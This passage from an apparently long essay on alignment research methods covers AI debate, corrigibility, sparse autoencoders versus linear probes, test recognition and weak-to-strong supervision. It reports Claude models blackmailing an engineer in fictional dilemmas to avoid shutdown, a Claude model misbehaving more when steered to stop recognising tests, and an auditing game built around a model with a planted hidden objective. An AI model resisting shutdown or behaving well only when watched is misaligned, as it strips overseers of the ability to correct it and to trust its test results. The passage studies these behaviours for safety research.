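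Turner's theorems gave these critics something precise to examine, and the distinctions the critics drew are closer to the original worry than his formulas were. His own revisions mostly improved the version of the problem that reinforcement-learning theory could express, and he stopped proving theorems when he wanted to get closer to the original problem.

### Debate and the honest player's workload

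In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise a system whose work they couldn't check themselves. Two competing AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge, which Irving and his colleagues hoped would make lying harder than exposing a lie.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's reason for optimism came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. NP contains the problems for which someone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger, contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if this takes an enormous amount of time. A judge who hears one system's argument is like someone checking a solution to an NP problem. They showed that a judge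 with the same limits could answer any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters.

To prove that White can force a win in a board game, for example, someone must show that White has a move after which, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end. There are far too many possible games to check them all. But if both players are perfect, the judge needs to watch only one game, because each player will steer it towards any mistake in the other's claim.

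They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a network that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits, and with six chosen by the debaters it identified 88.9%. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could mislead the judge by choosing pixels selectively, but they couldn't make pixels up, whereas people who argue in words can make false claims.

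Trials with human debaters exposed a more serious problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. If exactly one of the argument's hundred steps is wrong and she has to guess which to challenge, she will pick a sound one 99 times in 100, and the judge will think the argument has survived. The problem did not appear in the original theorem because the theorem assumed perfect players, who would always find the mistake.

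In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras therefore asked instead what an honest debater could prove with a realistic amount of computation. They designed rules under which she can win with a manageable number of steps even if her opponent can use exponentially more. They also assumed that there is a manageable step-by-step argument for the right answer, with steps that a person could judge. This assumption excludes much of what makes powerful systems hard to supervise, because a system may recognise the right answer without being able to explain the reasons for it.

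The same three researchers addressed obfuscation more directly in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake and only has to say how likely each smaller claim is. The prover wins by showing that the estimates are wrong. This means an honest estimator doesn't have to do vastly more work than a dishonest prover.

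This requires assuming stability, which means that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer much. The hundred-step argument isn't stable in this sense. Its conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰) if each step independently has a 99% chance. An honest prover must therefore find an argument that doesn't depend on so many steps all being right. Nobody knows how many of the important questions in alignment have such arguments.

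Experiments with language models have been encouraging in a narrower case, where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Like the pixels, passages from a story are evidence that the judge can trust. A future supervisor would more often have all the information but be unable to follow the reasoning, and these experiments provide less evidence about that case.

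Debate is better evidence than Turner's theorems that results from familiar tools can later lead to a better statement of the problem. The researchers began with a question about perfect players, learned from people what was wrong with it, and then asked about players with limited abilities, who are much closer to the systems that need supervising. Complexity theory let them describe the mistake exactly and state what each repair requires, although it didn't reveal the mistake. Some of the original problem remains in those requirements. None of the theorems shows that training will produce a debater that plays well and honestly, so a safety case built on debate needs separate evidence for that.

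### Corrigibility with ranked goals

In 2025 Aran Nayebi used complexity theory and game theory to model alignment as a conversation in which *N* agents, some human and some artificial, try to agree about *M* objectives to within a small error ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε), even if they all reason perfectly. He concluded that aligning a system with all human values is intractable, and that researchers should look for a small set of values to target instead.

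Nayebi chose corrigibility, which MIRI's researchers had tried to formalise in 2015. If an agent has a single score to maximise, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the value of keeping its off-switch working. Nayebi therefore gave the agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The fourth score is a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner had called pointless three years before.

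Nayebi proved that the best policy for such an agent is corrigible, including over many steps and when the agent can't observe everything. He also bounded the chance of failure when the agent learns or plans imperfectly.

A well-known problem with strict priorities is that an agent that is never quite certain of having met the first may spend all its effort making sure, and never get to the others. Nayebi's answer is to calculate the safety scores only one step ahead, so that the agent can, for example, fully satisfy the first one by waiting for a person's approval. This works in the model, but developers would still have to train a real system to treat its safety goals that way.

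His revision is closer to the original problem than Turner's theorems are in one respect, because he starts with a property that people want and asks what would guarantee it. He also acknowledges that he has replaced human values with something smaller. But a limit on the damage from training errors is useful only if the errors are small, and nobody has yet shown how to keep them that small when training a powerful system.

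## Does feedback from a tool track the original problem?

Turner could check whether his theorems were correct, but he couldn't tell from that whether he was getting closer to aligned AI. Interpretability researchers had the same difficulty with a tool that gave them far more feedback. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. From 2023, researchers put enormous effort into SAEs and measured steady improvement, but when they tried SAEs on tasks outside interpretability, the results were mostly disappointing.

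### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers who tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time found that many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the patterns before they can interpret the network.

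An SAE takes the activations at one place in the model as a vector *x* and computes a much longer list of feature activations:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*).

It then rebuilds the original by adding up one fixed direction *d*ᵢ, of length 1, for each active feature:

*x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. Some later designs penalise the number of active features instead of the total size of their activations. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. They look at the text that activates each feature most strongly and try to name the feature.

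*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) showed that the method worked on a small language model. Anthropic hoped it would eventually let people "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside", and thought the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Nanda's team at DeepMind hoped for a readable version of any activation, which would have made much other interpretability work easier.

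### What the scores measured

Researchers compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on this. It found designs that scored better and showed that SAEs still worked on frontier models. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* the team says that for the first six months it learned little about whether SAEs could do what it wanted. Zero reconstruction error would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant.

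For example, suppose *x* has a squared length of 1, and one concept contributes a separate component of length 0.1. Leaving the concept out adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. Including it adds a penalty of λ × 0.1, which is 0.03 if λ is 0.3, so the total loss is lower without it. The SAE could still account for up to 99% of the activation, but the missing 1% might be the component that indicates the model is lying.

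*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features because they had put them there. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers can't repeat the check on a real model because nobody has a list of its true features.

Readability scores can mislead too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team describe an extreme case in which a small group of unreadable features does all the reconstruction and each remaining feature responds to one particular pair of words. In an SAE with 131,000 features, more than 90% could be perfectly readable without explaining anything about the model. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

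*EIS XIII*, a May 2024 commentary on Anthropic's SAE research, warned fairly early that the work had yet to show SAEs were more useful in practice than baselines, the simpler methods engineers would otherwise use.

### Tests on outside tasks

The DeepMind team eventually looked for a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. It wanted an objective measure, a result that others cared about, and a setting in which SAEs might have an advantage. Smith and colleagues admit that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". Because they had chosen a task that seemed to suit SAEs, a failure would be more informative.

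They tried to detect users' harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a forbidden request. Others contained alarming text but asked for something harmless, such as a word count. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training prompts.

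An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe built from a few readable SAE features to ignore those patterns and work better on unfamiliar prompts. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on those prompts. The score is the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about twenty features was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

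In another test, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. It scored 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it would rank about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with about one in a thousand for the original probe. The information the SAE discarded mattered mainly when conditions changed, which is the situation people worry about in alignment.

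Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why their prediction had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs might also have missed some of the relevant concepts, or learned misleading patterns just as well as useful ones.

They did find one use for SAEs, which was exposing a flaw in their data. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed.

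Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar verdict in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which covered more than a hundred data sets. They concentrated on hard conditions, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and changes in the kind of text. They compared a toolbox of standard probes with one that also included SAE probes. This test was generous to SAEs, because SAE probes that usually lost could still improve the toolbox in the cases where they won. The larger toolbox wasn't consistently better. Simple methods, such as looking at the text on which a linear probe scored highest, could also match SAEs at exposing flaws in a data set.

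In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them. They "really wanted SAEs to win", but each improvement disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

*AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a model to include a chosen concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these made the total zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs did worse than several simple baselines.

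Later work has weakened this result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from picking the wrong features. But their method relies on labels, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need any. Jørgensen and Hansen also found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, although researchers had spent years improving the trade-off between sparsity and error.

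Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Of these tasks, detecting deception is the most closely related to what alignment researchers fear.

### What the features did reveal

Most of these tests began with a concept the researchers had already chosen. SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers have used them to find that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and have used a closely related method to find that models sometimes plan ahead as they write. Nanda's team concludes that SAEs are powerful for this kind of discovery, but that anyone who already knows what they want to study should build a data set for it.

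The best-known attempt to test discovery is a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. One group trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that score answers during training. These systems can reward odd behaviours, and the model had learned 52 of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. After an open-ended period, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause. Three teams discovered the hidden objective, using SAEs among other methods. The fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's weights or training data.

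This is better feedback than a reconstruction score, because the organisers knew the right answer and the teams didn't. But the successful teams could search a sample of the training data, and a small fraction of it consisted of obviously suspicious documents about the behaviours. Nanda's team says that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" and considers it highly unclear whether they would work on a real case. Ordinary semantic search of the data was also a good baseline. If a model developed a hidden goal by itself, its training data might not contain any such documents.

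### When the model recognises the test

Tests on outside tasks become less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when Lindsey's team used steering to make it less able to recognise tests.

To build a steering vector, researchers take a pair of prompts that differ mainly in the concept of interest, such as whether the situation is a test. They record the model's activations on each, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and compute the difference *v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. While the model works on another task, they replace its activations *h* with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength of the steering. The best vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts.

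Nanda's team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier, but they did not beat this method. The researchers' general skill at working with activations turned out to be more useful than their favourite tool. Making the tests more realistic would have been difficult because the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce realistic tests.

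The difference between two prompts may contain more than the intended concept. Suppose the difference is *v* = *t* + 0.3*g*, where *t* represents "this is a test" and *g* is part of what makes the model behave well. Subtracting *v* would weaken both, and some of the 8% would be misbehaviour caused by the steering. Nanda's team doubts that this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but considers it important to check. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance of that size causes misbehaviour, but not whether *v* contains *g*. The true rate could be below 8% if the steering caused some of the misbehaviour, or above 8% if it removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

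Anthropic had a warning because a fall to exactly 0% looked too good. If the rate had fallen from 12% to 9% for the same reason, it might have passed for ordinary progress. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's approach, says the approach's central gap is that it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. The team does recommend that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own tasks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The reviewer asks who should look for such flaws, when and how.

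### Training on the test

Training a model to improve a score can also make the score misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three such tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data.

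| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI more often explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests, the last two data sets did equally well, though they needed different amounts of text. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits, in which training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained to give advice did best overall. They call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

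Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than several later Claude models. Its ability to recognise tests and its training on scenarios much like some of them could both have improved its scores without making it any safer elsewhere.

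The advice data also show how easily researchers could abandon a good idea after a poor result. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, Kutasov and colleagues found a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Someone who had tried only that version might well have concluded that advice doesn't help.

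Anthropic still has no general solution to this problem. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and his team now studies how training will shape a model's behaviour in new settings. Separate audits are a better check than tests the model was trained to pass, but they also cover only situations someone has thought of.

### Back to neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned the reason for building SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they could describe a model's computation about as sparsely with its own neurons as with SAE features. If so, researchers could trace how a model produces an answer without first training a second network to approximate it.

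In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of one open language model that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that another 7% or so have two related jobs and that only about 2–4% remain unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for readability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

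Cammarata blames weak tools and flawed network designs for the earlier impression. Early researchers studied the image-recognition model InceptionV1, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed readable. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and data, 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also thinks that many neurons look muddled because they come to detect things associated with what they first detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

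His account of the original evidence for superposition is more troubling. He and a colleague introduced the idea with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit he saw, and he now says that nothing later in the network reads the combination back out. If he is right, much of the field spent years separating patterns that were never mixed in the way researchers believed, and better reconstruction scores could not have revealed the mistake.

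Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a technical companion to the essay, but its figures for how few neurons matter come from a single model.

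inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in prediction error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model has to keep for each word or word fragment falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many. A person trying to follow its reasoning would have more to read, even if every neuron were perfectly clear.

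In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, made progress by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. In both cases it contributes the name John, since the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

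Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on outside tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge without deleting it. Neurons, like SAEs, are useful for finding out what went wrong, but classifiers trained on labelled examples are usually better at detecting something already known.

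### How much of the detour was waste

Nanda's team thinks it made significant tactical errors with SAEs and would have progressed much faster by measuring its work on outside tasks. This seems right, because the test whose results disappointed Smith and colleagues needed only a few thousand prompts and a linear probe, a method much older than SAEs. Someone could have tried a small version soon after the first SAEs appeared, but the DeepMind team didn't publish its results until 2025.

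Some of the effort was useful. Researchers could hardly have learned that SAEs are better at discovery than detection without building some good ones, and a failed test on a crude early version would have persuaded few people. The negative results also don't rule out other uses. Smith and colleagues stress that a given task may be a poor fit for SAEs, and they kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

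Defenders of tool-led research can fairly say that the field ended up with better questions. Researchers now ask what a method lets people do that they couldn't do before, and what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. But neither question came from reconstruction scores. Researchers reached the first by comparing SAEs with simple alternatives on somebody else's task, and the second by re-examining old evidence about neurons.

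The behaviour being studied is also getting closer to the original problem. Lindsey's team now tries to establish what Claude models were "thinking" when they attacked real systems. These attacks are real misbehaviour, so nobody has to argue that they resemble it. But nobody planted the cause, so investigators can't check their explanation against a known answer, as the organisers of the auditing game could. They can only test it by predicting what the model will do under changed conditions and seeing whether it does.

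## How to show that a simpler problem preserves the original one

Researchers spent years improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders before they learned how little better scores helped on tasks other than reconstruction. A researcher who substitutes a simpler problem for the one she cares about can write down early how the two connect. The kind of connection determines what she can conclude from success or failure.

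### What success and failure imply

Call the original problem P and the simpler one Q. In a reduction, the researcher supplies some assumptions, A, and argues that

Q solved and A true ⇒ P solved.

A surveyor uses a reduction to find the width of a river she can't cross. She stands opposite a tree on the far bank, walks a distance *d* along her own bank, and measures the angle θ between the bank and her line of sight to the tree. The width is *d* × tan θ. If she wasn't directly opposite the tree when she started, her answer is wrong, and measuring *d* and θ more carefully won't reveal the mistake. Much of the risk in a reduction comes from its assumptions, and better work on Q doesn't reduce that risk.

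A relaxation instead lets us infer that P is impossible if Q is, because any solution to P would also solve Q. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* applies this to computing power: a problem that nobody can solve with an unlimited amount is certainly out of reach with a limited amount. Solving Q implies much less about P. Shannon published his work on chess in 1950, but a computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until 47 years later. Inferring that P is impossible also requires an argument that Q is impossible, since a researcher who gives up on Q has learned only that it was too hard for her.

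A method's result on a proxy task is evidence about whether it will work on the original problem, but doesn't prove that it will or won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives her method a 10% chance of working on future systems. A method that would work has a 90% chance of passing her test today, and one that wouldn't has a 60% chance. Passing raises her estimate to about 14%, while failing lowers it to under 3%. A test like this, which useless methods often pass, is better for discarding ideas than for confirming them.

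A common mistake is to show that a simpler problem Q is a special case of the original problem P, and then treat a solution to Q as a solution to P. Pythagoras's theorem relates the sides of right-angled triangles, but it doesn't give the sides of other triangles. A special case is a relaxation, since anything that solves all of P also solves Q. The mistake is easy to make because Q is a true instance of P. For example, a lie told on instruction is a lie, but a method that works on such lies may not work on others.

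### The link in five entries

A short written form makes this mistake harder to overlook. The researcher states the original problem without using her tool's vocabulary, states the simpler problem, and lists the assumptions that connect them. She then says which difficulty of the original problem remains in the simpler one and names a result that would show the connection doesn't hold. She avoids the tool's vocabulary in the first step because someone who writes "find the deception feature" has already assumed that there is one.

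Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, attempts a statement of P for the whole field. In his sense, people have solved the problem if they:

- avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems that seek power against their users' and designers' intentions end up dominant
- gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI
- build superintelligent AI agents
- can safely draw on those agents' main beneficial abilities

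This doesn't mention activations, rewards or debates. Carlsmith also doesn't require the solution to last forever, to work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or to give AI systems perfect motives. He hopes that safe superintelligent systems would help with whatever remained.

Carlsmith's list of dangerous behaviours includes intentionally misrepresenting safety-relevant facts, such as a system's motives or abilities. A deception researcher can take this as P, although solving it would not solve his whole problem, because an honest system might still resist shutdown. The table shows the form filled in for a detector that reads a model's written reasoning and has learned from explicit admissions. Nanda's team used this example to illustrate a flawed proxy task.

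| Entry | Lie detector trained on explicit admissions |
|---|---|
| Original problem | Developers can tell when a very capable AI system is intentionally misleading them about its motives or abilities. |
| Simpler problem | Pick out a current model's lies when its reasoning contains an admission such as "I should lie now". |
| Bridging assumptions | Systems that mislead developers write admissions. The detector recognises unfamiliar wordings. Training doesn't teach systems to leave the admissions out. |
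| Difficulty that survives | None. The original problem is hard because the system hides its intention. |
| Result that would break the link | A model knowingly misleads someone without writing any admission. |

The project fails on the entry about difficulty, and a better detector wouldn't help. Suppose models write an admission 5% of the time when they mislead developers, and the detector catches 99% of those lies and 10% of the others. It would catch 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 14%, of all the lies, while scoring 99% on its benchmark. Another warning sign is that a simple text search for phrases like "I should lie" might do nearly as well on Q. A quick way to test any proposed reduction is to look for something that solves Q but obviously doesn't solve P.

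The researcher can repair the project by restoring some of the concealment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls a model honest if it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. She therefore needs evidence of belief other than a confession. She could ask a model the same question many times when it has nothing to gain by lying, and then again when a truthful answer would get it retrained. If it is reliably right in the first situation and wrong in the second, it may well be lying, even if its reasoning contains no admission. Her new bridging assumption would be that the model changed its answer on purpose and wasn't just confused by the longer prompt. She could test this by adding equally long prompts that give it no incentive to lie.

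### Which constraints to drop

Turner recommends making many simplifying assumptions while keeping part of the difficulty. Wentworth's *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* gives a rule for choosing which part to keep. He recommends dropping the constraints that will be easy to satisfy later, which he calls slack, and keeping the rest, which he calls taut. When he plans a Christmas visit to his parents, he books the flight without thinking about how to reach the airport, because he could get there in several ways. Someone who went to the airport on 22 December and only then looked for a flight would probably have to abandon the plan.

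In an unfamiliar field, Wentworth finds the taut constraints by proposing crude solutions and studying how they fail. His example is putting an object into orbit without a big rocket. Two crude solutions are to lift it with a weather balloon or throw it off an extremely tall tower. Either would get it to space, or very nearly, but it would fall back down, because to stay in orbit it has to travel sideways at more than 20 times the speed of sound. Sideways speed is therefore the taut constraint, while height is slack. Someone who worked only on height could improve balloons for years without getting closer to orbit.

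Benson-Tilsen's game of proposing and attacking designs for a safe AGI works in much the same way. Wentworth adds a step where players look for loopholes in the constraint they have just found. Mathematicians do this when they alternate between trying to prove a claim and construct a counterexample. An obstacle that keeps stopping very different proposals is probably taut, and a relaxation that drops it is probably not very useful.

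### Hardest part first

When a project has several steps, the researcher also has to decide which to try first. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recalls that he used to start with the easy steps, then meet a fundamental obstacle at the hard one and have to scrap the whole plan.

Suppose a project has steps that take 3, 2 and 1 months, with success chances of 90%, 80% and 20%. All three must succeed, and the researcher stops at the first failure. In that order, the expected time is

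3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 5.52 months.

In the reverse order, it is

1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.88 months.

The project has a 14.4% chance of success whether the hard step comes first or last. Someone who kept starting similar projects would complete one about every 13 months by doing the hard step first, and one about every 38 months by leaving it until last.

"Hardest first" is only an approximation, because a long step uses a lot of time even when it fails. Steinhardt's more exact rule is to begin with the step that has the highest failure rate per unit of time, log(1/*p*)/*t*, where *p* is its chance of success and *t* is how long it takes. A ten-month step with a 50% chance of success has a rate of about 0.07 per month, and a one-month step with a 90% chance has a rate of about 0.11, so the safer step should come first.

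He also advises looking for quick information about every step before completing any of them. The researcher with the lie detector could collect fifty cases in which models had misled people and read the models' reasoning. If few of the models had written an admission, she would have lost perhaps a week instead of training a detector for nothing.

This advice is harder to follow in alignment than the calculation implies. The calculation assumes that the hard step fails visibly after a month, but Wentworth's Alice needed several months to learn that she wasn't making progress, and even then she hadn't shown that her problem was impossible. Researchers also disagree about which step is hardest. Wentworth thinks that someone who has no idea which it is can reasonably start with an easy-looking part to learn more about the problem. That person would then need to notice when they had learned enough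 to move on.

### Low-stakes alignment

Christiano made a careful relaxation of the alignment problem in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He wanted to study how to find a good training objective separately from how to make a system pursue that objective reliably. Researchers call these two problems outer and inner alignment, but he thought the distinction was too loose for research. He therefore considered situations in which any small set of decisions matters little, so developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens.

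Suppose an AI system makes *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, and let *k* be the number of decisions it makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to do almost as well as an aligned system would have done, with a total shortfall of at most

O(ρ*k*√*T*),

which means some constant times ρ*k*√*T*. If the constant is 1, ρ is 1 and *k* is 10, the shortfall after 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The guarantee is useless if ρ is enormous, because a single decision could then be a catastrophe.

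Christiano argues that in this setting a perfect objective would be nearly enough. A system might behave badly when its circumstances changed, but training would soon correct it, and its mistakes in the meantime would do little harm. The proof requires a convex loss, and the losses used to train neural networks are not convex. He expects something similar to hold for networks but says that the argument is heuristic.

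He also explains which assumptions he rejected. He didn't assume that models generalise correctly whenever their objective is good, because that would have hidden how they generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't, which he considers a core part of the problem. He also didn't assume that models are trying to achieve a low training loss, because that might have led him to rely on rewarding models for very long-term predictions, which he thinks is basically a dead end.

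Christiano's low-stakes problem preserves one serious difficulty of the original. Even if every large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could make the world steadily worse if people didn't understand what any of the pieces were for. The low-stakes problem leaves out sudden catastrophes, the half of the original problem that Christiano didn't quite know how to formulate. He started with low stakes partly because he could define it, which is a tool-led reason. But he also expected a solution to involve finding out what a model knows, which should help with catastrophes too.

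One reviewer liked the relaxation but noted that its value depends on how much of the danger lies in the inner half. The same reviewer later wrote that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment. Even if that is right, we learn little about P from it. Anthropic's finding that alignment training often generalises poorly is compatible with the reviewer's claim, because developers can retrain after every surprise when stakes are low. When stakes are high, the first surprise could leave them no chance to retrain.

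### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted an experiment on how people could supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They replaced the people with a small language model and the smarter system with a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, used its often mistaken answers to train the large model, and compared the result with a large model trained on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

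PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, then PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that encouraged confident predictions, which may help a student disagree with a mistaken supervisor. Results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their models.

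Burns and colleagues are clear about the logic. They describe a general problem in which a weak supervisor oversees a stronger model, and they treat both their experiment and the supervision of superhuman AI as instances of it. Solving one instance doesn't solve another, so the experiment is a proxy. They list two differences that could make their results too optimistic:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may learn to imitate human errors. The large models in the experiment had no special training in imitating small ones.
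- The large models had read text by people who could already do many of the tasks. Superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out if nobody has ever demonstrated them.

They also propose ways to find out how much these differences matter. Researchers could have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's best models and see whether the results look similar. To study the second difference, they had an old image classifier supervise a newer vision model that was originally trained without labels. The newer model still did much better than its supervisor, which is encouraging, though people can label those images easily.

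Later work gives more reason to doubt the link. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that with the basic method, PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. This is a problem because people hope to supervise systems far more capable than themselves. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalise well, and its confidence has to match its accuracy. Both conditions are hard for people to meet when they can't follow what a system is doing.

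### A safety case with gaps

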